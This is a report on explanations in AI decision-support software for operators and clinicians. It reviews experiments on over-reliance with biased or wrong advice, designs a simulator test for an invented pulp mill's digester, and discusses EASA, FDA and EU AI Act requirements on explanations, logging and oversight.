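In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) used a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most of the 48 participants were students, mainly of chemical engineering. All participants had on-screen procedures for dealing with alarms. Twenty-five also had software that identified the fault, warned of its consequences and recommended actions, such as setting the nitrogen flow to 5.6 cubic metres an hour.

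The group with the software reacted faster in two of the three scenarios. In the third, where the reactor could overheat while a field operator dealt with the fault, reaction times did not differ significantly.

The researchers used two measures of situation awareness, meaning how well people understood the state of the plant and what was likely to happen next. Questions asked during the scenarios showed significantly lower awareness in the group with the software, but a questionnaire after each scenario showed no significant difference. The questions asked during the scenarios are probably the better evidence, because people may not notice that they have lost track of a process.

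The overall workload score did not differ significantly between the groups, although Mietkiewicz and colleagues conclude that the software reduced workload. Of the score's six components, only frustration was lower with the software. Heart rate was also lower, but this result was borderline.

*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) appears to report the same experiment, with the same simulator, group sizes and ethics approval, so the two papers should not count as separate confirmations. Situation awareness was lower with the software according to the results section, but higher according to the abstract. Eye-tracking showed that participants who had the software looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. They recovered from the faults faster, but the final consequences for the plant were nearly the same in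 both groups.

The experiment compared software with no software, so it cannot show what the explanations contributed. It cannot measure over-reliance either, because Abbas and colleagues treated the software's settings as the best available, and following them was nearly always the correct decision. The lower awareness suggests that these participants might have struggled if the software had failed or given bad advice.

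### Clinicians with deliberately biased advice

The largest of these experiments with professionals did include bad advice. For *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and estimated the likelihood that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

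The clinicians diagnosed two patients without help, and then six with AI predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a reasonably accurate model, and for the other three, from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the clinicians also saw a heat map over the X-ray showing which areas had most influenced the prediction.

| Help from AI | Change in accuracy from 73.0% |
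|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat map | −9.1 points |

The heat maps did not significantly change the harm from biased advice. The estimated reduction was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heat maps may have removed more than half of the harm or slightly increased it.

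Even an accurate explanation of a flawed model does not help operators who cannot recognize the flaw in it. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat map highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, which lie outside the lungs and have nothing to do with pneumonia. Some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it. Jabbour explains that clinicians have to understand both what the explanation shows and what that implies about the model.

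Experience reduces the effect of wrong suggestions but doesn't eliminate it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists were accurate 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

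In another trial, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans, first alone, then with an AI prediction, and then with the prediction and a heat map. According to the review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, the prediction raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding the heat map raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

### Written reasons for radiologists

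Heat maps show which parts of an image influenced a model's output but give doctors no reasoning to examine. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested written explanations on 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no help. The others received a diagnosis from the language model GPT-4 without a real explanation, a diagnosis with step-by-step reasons, or a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each.

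Radiologists who received step-by-step reasons were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who had no help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who received only a diagnosis. This is the most favourable result for explanations among the trials with professionals.

However, the step-by-step reasons did not clearly reduce over-reliance. When GPT-4 was wrong, the radiologists followed it 30.4% of the time if it gave step-by-step reasons, and 25.0% to 30.6% of the time if it gave a diagnosis with only a few remarks, depending on whether those remarks were correct.

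Some of the benefit may also have come from better advice, because asking GPT-4 for its reasons changed its diagnoses. It was right in 16 of the 20 cases when it reasoned step by step and in 15 when it gave only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference and still found an advantage from showing the reasons. But when they compared only the cases in which GPT-4 was right for every group or wrong for every group, the advantage was no longer statistically significant.

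The list of five diagnoses did badly, as radiologists chose the first one 63.3% to 80.0% of the time when it was wrong. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 made mistakes on different cases in each group, but it suggests that showing alternatives is not enough to make people question the advice. A list gives a reason for each possibility but, unlike a two-sided explanation, no reasons against the recommended one.

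### The case for explanations that make advice easy to check

Some researchers attribute disappointing results to the kind of explanation tested. Fok and Weld (2024) argue that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the person verify the advice. Most explanations describe how the model reached its answer, which doesn't establish whether the answer is right.

In the invented digester case, an operator would find it difficult to check the forecast using the explanation "the alkali reading raised the forecast by 1.5". The explanation "the forecast depends on an alkali reading of 18.2%, and this morning's laboratory sample gave 19.6%" alerts the operator to a possible fault and includes the evidence for it.

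Checking takes time, and an operator will reasonably skip a check that costs more than it saves. A check is worth making if

c < p × d × L

where c is the cost of the check, p the probability that the advice is wrong, d the probability that the check reveals this, and L the loss from following wrong advice. Suppose that one recommendation in five is wrong, that comparing the analyser with a laboratory sample reveals 60% of the wrong ones, and that following a wrong one costs €5,000. The comparison then saves 0.2 × 0.6 × €5,000 = €600 on average. An explanation can help by making the check cheaper or more likely to reveal a fault. If it sends the operator to inspect the wood chips when the analyser is at fault, d falls almost to zero, although the operator may feel that they have checked.

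*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and others in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. In the same study, sources and visible inconsistencies made people rely less on wrong answers.

But the means of checking must also be quick and easy to understand. The biased heat maps in the X-ray trial contained a visible clue, but many clinicians did not act on it. PaperTrail's detailed links also did not lead the hurried NASA staff to change their drafts more. The argument from verifiability is therefore a good guide for designing explanations, but a mill still has to test whether its operators check the recommendations.

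### A test for the invented mill

The mill should run its test on a simulator, because wrong advice would be dangerous on a live digester. It should tell the operators beforehand that some recommendations will be wrong, but not which ones, and go through the wrong ones with them afterwards.

Unless a study deliberately includes some incorrect advice, it can show only the benefits of agreeing with the software. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the advice was correct, a limitation its authors acknowledge. In such a study, anything that makes people follow the advice more often will also make them more accurate.

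The planted errors should resemble faults that could occur in practice, and some correct advice should come with a bad reason. Otherwise operators could learn to judge the advice by how well the explanation is written. The table gives four cases.

| Situation in the simulator | Recommendation | Explanation | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| The liquor is weak and the analyser is sound | Right | Correctly names low alkali | Whether operators accept good advice |
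| The analyser has drifted and the liquor is at full strength | Wrong | Correctly names the low reading | Whether the explanation leads them to check the analyser |
| A pump is failing and the forecast is too low | Wrong: 2 °C is too little | Leaves alkali out | Whether they notice an omission |
| The liquor is weak and the chips are wet | Right | Wrongly blames the chips | Whether a false reason leads them to reject good advice or inspect the wrong equipment |

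Every operator should work on some cases with explanations and some without. The cases without explanations should still show the recommendation and sensor readings, so that only the explanation differs. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) also recommends including a condition without explanations, because a score for one type of explanation means little on its own. If the mill wants to try a two-sided explanation, or compare a template with a narrative, each version needs its own set of cases. A few cases without the software would show how well operators decide unaided.

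The participants should be the mill's own operators. Students are easier to recruit, but they lack the knowledge that lets an operator recognize bad advice and the habits that might lead an operator to ignore the explanation. Kenny and colleagues also tested whether language models could stand in for human participants, and suggest using them only alongside user testing. The mill could use one to discard confusing wording before operators spend time on it.

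Tests should give operators as much time as they would have on a shift, which may be only a few minutes to consider a recommendation while other alarms are sounding. The simulator should include those alarms and speed up the slow parts of the process. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used static written cases or structured tasks, in which doctors do not have to gather information and talk to a patient at the same time.

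The number of wrong recommendations determines how small an effect the test can detect. The mill needs about 40 decisions on wrong advice in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in over-reliance from 50% to 80%, and nearly 400 for a rise from 50% to 60%. If 20 operators each receive 40 recommendations, half of them with explanations, and 8 of the 40 are wrong, the test yields 80 decisions on wrong advice in each condition. That is enough to detect a rise of roughly 22 points, though the smallest detectable rise is likely to be somewhat larger because decisions by the same operator tend to be similar. Several mills would have to combine their results to detect smaller effects.

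Before the test, the mill should choose its main measures and decide what result would justify using the explanations. It should give priority to over-reliance and under-reliance, weighted by how much harm each kind of mistake does. The researchers should also record how long each decision took, what operators did after rejecting advice, and how well they answered occasional questions about the state of the plant. Trust ratings can be included as a secondary measure, but if trust and over-reliance both rise, the mill should not use the explanations in that form.

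## Using explanations in live work and meeting the rules

Suppose the invented mill has run its simulator test and chosen an explanation that helps its operators. On a real shift, the operators also have to attend to alarms, radio calls and other equipment. The mill still has to decide when the explanation appears, how much of it the operator sees at once, and what happens when the operator has no time to read it. Regulators in aviation, medicine and several other fields now address these choices.

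### What the operator sees first

The corrected text for the invented digester is about 100 words long and takes around half a minute to read. That is a small price when a temperature change takes hours to show in the pulp, but operators will not pay it every time the forecast moves. The mill could cut the first screen to what an operator needs in order to decide:

*Advice: raise the cooking temperature by 2 °C, the most the plant allows in one step. Kappa forecast 32, target 28. Effect of the change: not estimated.*

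*The alkali charge is low, so Kappa may end up above 32. Check why.*

One press would open a second screen showing the contributions with their baseline and usual ranges. From there the operator could open the sensor records, similar past shifts and the relevant manual pages. The warning about alkali has to stay on the first screen, because an operator who sees nothing odd in the advice has no reason to open the second.

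The software should also show a new explanation when either the recommended action or the main reason for it changes. If the forecast varies between 31.8 and 32.1 for three hours, operators will learn to ignore a new explanation every few minutes. But if the advice stays at 2 °C while the main reason changes from a low temperature to wet chips, operators need to know.

### Thirty-two pilots choosing an airport

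Software can support operators before it has a recommendation to explain. When a flight cannot land at its destination, the pilots have to choose another airport. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) uses this decision to compare software that recommends an airport in an emergency with software that supports pilots throughout the flight.

The 32 professional pilots came from four German airlines and had a median of 2,500 flight hours. They flew a simulator beside a tablet that listed nearby airports, with the weather, runways, distance and fuel remaining on arrival for each. Eight pilots used each of four versions of the tablet display.

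| Version | In normal flight | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Basic table | Nothing | The list of airports |
| Recommendations | Nothing | The list, with up to three recommended airports |
| Continuous support | The list, with possible problems highlighted | New highlights to suit the emergency, but no recommendation |
| Both | The list, with possible problems highlighted | Up to three recommended airports |

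Each pilot faced an engine failure, a passenger with a suspected heart attack, and the sudden closure of Hamburg airport about an hour before the scheduled landing. In the Hamburg case, the software recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. But many other flights to Hamburg would also divert to Hanover, and the software did not account for traffic. The pilots knew that it used only what was in its table.

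The researchers counted a pilot as over-reliant if they chose Hanover without thinking about traffic. One of the eight pilots with the basic table did so, compared with six of those with recommendations, four with continuous support and three with both. Only the increase from one to six was statistically significant (p = 0.02), and it would narrowly miss the 0.017 threshold set by the usual correction for three comparisons. The difference between recommendations alone and both together could easily be due to chance. The study's evidence that recommendations can stop people thinking of other factors is therefore stronger than its evidence that continuous support prevents this.

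Continuous support also introduced a bias. It highlighted slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, the main alternative to Hanover. Pilots considered the runways safe but found the red hard to ignore, and one said the red had made them look at Hanover. If the digester screen marks every unusual reading in red, operators may likewise focus on readings that make no difference.

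Differences in decision speed depended on how urgent the case was. After the engine failure, pilots with recommendations decided 85 seconds sooner than those with the basic table, a borderline difference (p = 0.066). Compared with the same basic-table group, pilots with continuous support decided 99 seconds sooner, and pilots with both decided 119 seconds sooner. In the medical emergency, pilots with both decided 82 seconds sooner than pilots with recommendations alone, which was also borderline (p = 0.073). In the Hamburg case, which was not urgent, decision speed did not differ significantly between the versions.

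Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to what pilots did beforehand. With continuous support, many had already picked an airport in case something urgent happened, so a matching recommendation only confirmed their plan. Pilots who saw a recommendation without this preparation had to verify it first. Timing started when the pilot opened the software or switched it to emergency mode, so it excluded the time spent preparing. That seems fair, since a minute matters much less in quiet flight than in an emergency.

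The mill could apply the same idea by showing drifting readings throughout the shift. An operator who has watched the alkali fall since six o'clock will already have a view of the problem when the advice arrives at nine.

In interviews afterwards, 17 pilots wanted to know exactly what the software took into account, such as whether the fuel figure included the final reserve. Only three asked why it had given a certain recommendation, and four asked how it weighted the criteria. Digester operators might similarly want to know whether "cooking temperature" is the setpoint or the reading, and whether the forecast is for pulp leaving the vessel now or in four hours. Unlike an attribution chart, a short definition beside each figure would answer these questions.

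Seventeen of the pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Some suggested that the software wait until they had made up their own minds. One compared this to a captain who keeps quiet about a favourite airport so that the first officer can give an independent opinion. Earlier experiments cited in the paper found that such delays make people engage more with the decision but also annoy them. On a slow process, the mill could ask operators for their own adjustment before showing them the software's, perhaps only for large changes.

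All but two of the participants were first officers, and the software used a hand-made scoring formula instead of a trained model. The pilots only had to announce which airport they chose, not fly there.

### When there is no time to read

The pilots considered fewer options when they had less time. In the medical emergency, they tended to consider only the first airport in the list, while in the Hamburg case almost all of them came up with their own options. When time is short, the order of a list may therefore influence people more than the reasons beside it, so designers should take as much care over the order as over the wording.

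The mill should work out the reasons for emergency actions in advance. Engineers and operators can agree on a procedure for each emergency, test it and practise it in the simulator. During an emergency, the screen then needs to show only what is happening, what to do, and any sign that the procedure does not apply. For example, if pressure in the hypothetical digester nears its limit, the screen could display an instruction to close the steam valve and show whether a second gauge confirms the reading. The software can save the full explanation for the review after the shift.

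Even under this arrangement, an operator who accepts a recommendation without time to check the evidence has not made an independent decision. If the operator has 20 seconds and the check takes two minutes, the mill is in effect relying on the software, and has to test and approve it on that basis.

### EASA's objectives for explanations

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has some of the most detailed guidance on explanations for end users. Its concept paper *First Usable Guidance for Level 1 Machine Learning Applications* covers software that assists a human, and treats explanations for users separately from those for developers and for investigators after an event. Its objectives for users cover eight qualities. The last column below applies these qualities to the invented digester, which is outside the agency's authority.

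| Quality | What the designers should do | At the digester |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Decide which outputs need an explanation | Explain the advice to add heat, but not a routine forecast of 28 |
| Clarity | Make the explanation clear and unambiguous | Write "temperature reading" or "temperature setpoint", never just "temperature" |
| Relevance | Help the user judge whether the advice is appropriate | Include the target of 28 and the 2 °C cap |
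| Level of detail | Suit the task and the user's expertise | Give operators a few sentences and process engineers every contribution |
| Timing | Allow for the urgency of the situation | Explain slow changes at once and emergencies afterwards |
| Further detail | Let the user ask for more | Put the sensor records one press away |
| Validity | Make sure the explanation is sound | Check every claim before display |
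| Reliability | Indicate how far the user can depend on the output | Give the forecast's past errors on shifts with low alkali |

Two of these qualities often conflict, because more detail takes longer to read. Letting users ask for more detail helps only if they have time to ask. Statements about reliability also need careful wording, since some operators at the copper mine and the pulp mill misunderstood the display of past precision. A sentence such as "on 20 similar shifts, the forecast was wrong by 1.5 on average" would be harder to misread.

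EASA describes the concept paper as a first set of objectives, not definitive guidance, and meant it to prepare companies for later rules. It has now proposed such rules in NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. The Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives the publication date as 10 November 2025. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the proposed framework includes explainability and human oversight, and classifies systems by their level of authority. A system's effect on safety then helps determine how much assurance it needs.

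The specifications are general. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to connect them to the regulations for each part of aviation. Until binding rules are in place, companies can use the concept paper to prepare for approval, but meeting its objectives does not guarantee approval.

In a more recent paper for the International Civil Aviation Organization, EASA says the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. The agency adds that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, because the person also needs training, clear responsibility, and a workable way to override the software and recover.

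### The FDA's test of independent review

In the United States, the quality of an explanation can affect whether the law treats clinical software as a medical device. A December 2016 law excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the criteria for this exclusion in its final guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency issued the guidance on 6 January 2026 and replaced it with a new version on 29 January.

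Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that, under the fourth criterion, the developer must intend the software to let health professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on those recommendations when diagnosing or treating an individual patient.

Urgent decisions are a problem under this criterion because a review takes time. A doctor with two minutes to act may have every reason on the screen but no time to compare them with the patient's record. The doctor then has to rely mainly on the recommendation, which is what the criterion is meant to prevent. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA has moved urgency from the third criterion, on the type of support the software gives, to the fourth, but that its overall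 approach to urgent decisions remains the same. The agency also considers how automated the software is, according to an article in the National Law Review.

If software fails the test, the FDA can regulate it as a device, but failing does not make it illegal. A longer explanation will not help software pass if nobody has time to read it.

The weak point is the term "time-critical", because, as Covington points out, the FDA has not explained when a decision counts as such. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the agency as treating software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as a device, which suggests a broad reading. Doctors could often review the basis of such a prediction within 24 hours, so the agency seems to be concerned with more than whether they have time to review it.

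Under the guidance, software that might qualify for the exclusion should provide relevant information about the individual patient and other "knowns and unknowns", according to a second article in the National Law Review. Software that recommends an antibiotic, for example, might show the patient's allergies and kidney function, and warn that the laboratory has not yet identified the bacteria. The doctor can then decide whether to wait for that result.

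As the law firm Frier Levitt notes, the FDA also recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, intended patients and required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. This helps doctors judge whether the software suits their patients, while the information about the individual patient helps them decide whether to follow a particular recommendation.

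### What the EU AI Act requires for operators

The EU AI Act places duties on the company that supplies an AI system (the provider) and on the organisation that uses it (the deployer). Its main requirements on explanations for operators apply to high-risk systems, which include certain safety components and systems for sensitive uses such as hiring and credit.

The European Commission's text of *Article 13* requires these systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The provider has to supply instructions that cover, among other things:

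- the system's purpose, its expected accuracy, and known circumstances that could affect that accuracy
- where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output
- the measures for human oversight, including any that help people interpret the output
- the maintenance the system needs, and any changes that the provider planned in advance.

The European Commission's text of *Article 14* requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, remain aware of automation bias (the tendency to over-rely on a machine), override its output and stop it safely.

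Neither article gives operators a right to a reason for every recommendation. A provider could probably meet much of Article 13 with a good manual. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since a warning does not remove the screen features that cause the bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* similarly argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes.

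Parliament and the Council postponed these requirements in July 2026 because the technical standards were late. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), Articles 13 and 14 apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that are, or are part of, regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes.

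Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to aviation and machinery. Instead, the EU will write corresponding requirements into the laws for those sectors, and EASA's proposals are part of this work.

Under the same regulation, software that only optimises performance or helps the user is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The invented digester software would therefore probably not be high-risk if it only steers the Kappa number and a separate system keeps pressure and temperature within safe limits. The mill would still have good reasons to explain the advice, but this law would probably not require it.

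### What affected people can ask for

The operator is seldom the only person with an interest in the reasons for a decision. When a loan officer uses software to decide on an application, the result also affects the applicant. The European Commission's text of *Article 86* gives people in the applicant's position a right to clear and meaningful explanations. The deployer must explain what role the AI system played in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects and that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

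The loan officer needs reasons before the decision, in lending terminology and with any missing data marked, while the applicant receives them afterwards and needs ordinary language. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that these explanations must enable people to challenge a decision effectively. An applicant who is told only "your score was too low" has nothing specific to dispute, but one who learns that the bank used the wrong income can correct it.

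The explanation given to the applicant also has to include the officer's reasons. If the officer refused the loan mainly because the business plan seemed weak, a list of the software's attributions would omit the main reason for the decision. The bank therefore needs to record the officer's reasons. It can word the two explanations differently, but the letter should give only reasons that the officer or the software used.

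Article 86 does not cover safety components in critical infrastructure. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* lists this infrastructure as critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. If a grid operator cuts power to a district on such a system's recommendation, the residents cannot use this article to find out why.

It is less clear when the right begins. The amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113* gives 2 August 2026 as the general starting date and does not postpone the chapter that contains Article 86. On that reading, the right already applies. But it covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III, and the rules that classify those systems as high-risk do not apply until 2 December 2027, so a bank could argue that no such systems exist before then. The European Commission's summary of *Article 26* includes the deployer's duty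 to tell people about AI-assisted decisions, but this duty is also postponed. Until it applies, some people may have a right to an explanation without learning that software was involved.

### Records for a later investigation

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26* says deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and generally for at least six months. These duties start on the same postponed dates.

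A log of recommendations alone would not help much if the question is whether an operator acted on a false reason. Suppose that the invented mill's laboratory measures a Kappa of 34.4 after the software forecast 32. The investigators would want to know whether the warning about alkali was on the screen, and they cannot find out by generating the explanation again. A language model may word it differently, and recalculated attributions can vary slightly. The software should therefore save:

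- the readings exactly as the model received them
- the versions of the model, the language model and the engineers' table
- the baseline and attributions
- the text on the screen, the time it appeared, and the results of the checks
- what the operator opened, what they did, and any reason they gave.

Such a record can prove that an operator opened a page, but not that they read or understood it. Operators may suspect that managers will use the record to blame them, and may start opening every page to be safe. The mill should agree with operators beforehand on who can see the record and for what purpose.

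Six months may be too short for a mill. The Swedish pulp mill operators sometimes looked back a year for a similar situation, and a rare fault in the model, such as the reversed effect of alkali, might not cause trouble twice in six months.

### Feedback from operators

Some of the paper mill operators objected to rating forecasts, but operators are more likely to give feedback if it takes one press and someone acts on it. When an operator rejects the advice, the screen could offer a few reasons, such as "reading looks wrong", "limit is out of date" or "already tried". If several operators report that the 2 °C cap belongs to an older vessel, an engineer should investigate and tell them the outcome.

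The pilots gave a different kind of feedback by editing the software's criteria, and five of them said they valued being able to do this. Some made edits because they disagreed with a criterion, others because the software had not recommended the airport they preferred. Those who got the software to recommend their preferred airport took this as confirmation of their choice. This is weak confirmation, because they had changed the criteria until they got that result. One pilot could not get the software to recommend his choice, and he reconsidered his decision.

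A mill would face a similar risk if it trained its software on which recommendations operators accepted. The software could learn to give familiar-looking advice and reasons that operators like. Laboratory Kappa measurements are better evidence of whether a forecast was right. Acceptances and complaints are more useful for finding confusing wording, faulty sensors and outdated limits.

### Rechecking after a change

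A correct explanation can become wrong within months if the software or the plant changes, and each kind of change calls for a different check. Article 13 requires instructions on maintenance and software updates, but a plant can also change while the software stays the same.

| Change at the invented mill | What could go wrong | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the forecasting model | An effect reverses or the baseline moves | Explanations of stored past cases, old against new |
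| Maintenance staff replace the alkali analyser | The new one reads higher or lower | Readings against laboratory samples |
| The mill buys a new kind of wood | The model has no experience of it | Forecast errors with that wood, separately |
| The supplier updates the language model | It makes different mistakes | Narratives for stored cases, including surprising signs |
| Managers lift the 2 °C cap | The screen still gives the cap as the reason | Templates, limits and the manual pages they link to |

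A change in the baseline is easy to overlook. Suppose the new model's average forecast is 29.0 instead of 28.0. A forecast of 32 is then 3.0 above average, when the day before it would have been 4.0 above. The contributions now add up to 3.0 instead of 4.0, and an operator who compares the two screens may conclude that the digester is running better. The software should tell operators that the baseline has changed and give the dates it covers.

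Engineers can automate much of this work by keeping a set of past shifts, including unusual ones, and running every new version on them. If the main reason for a forecast changes or the sign of a contribution reverses, an engineer should look at the case before the new version goes live. The change may be an improvement. For example, if retraining corrected the effect of alkali, the contribution of −0.6 would become positive, and engineers would have to remove the warning from the first screen.

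Repeating the full test with operators after every update would take too much of their time. The mill could repeat it only when an update changes what operators see, for example with a new layout or a switch from templates to narratives, or when a new model makes errors on different kinds of shift than the old one did.
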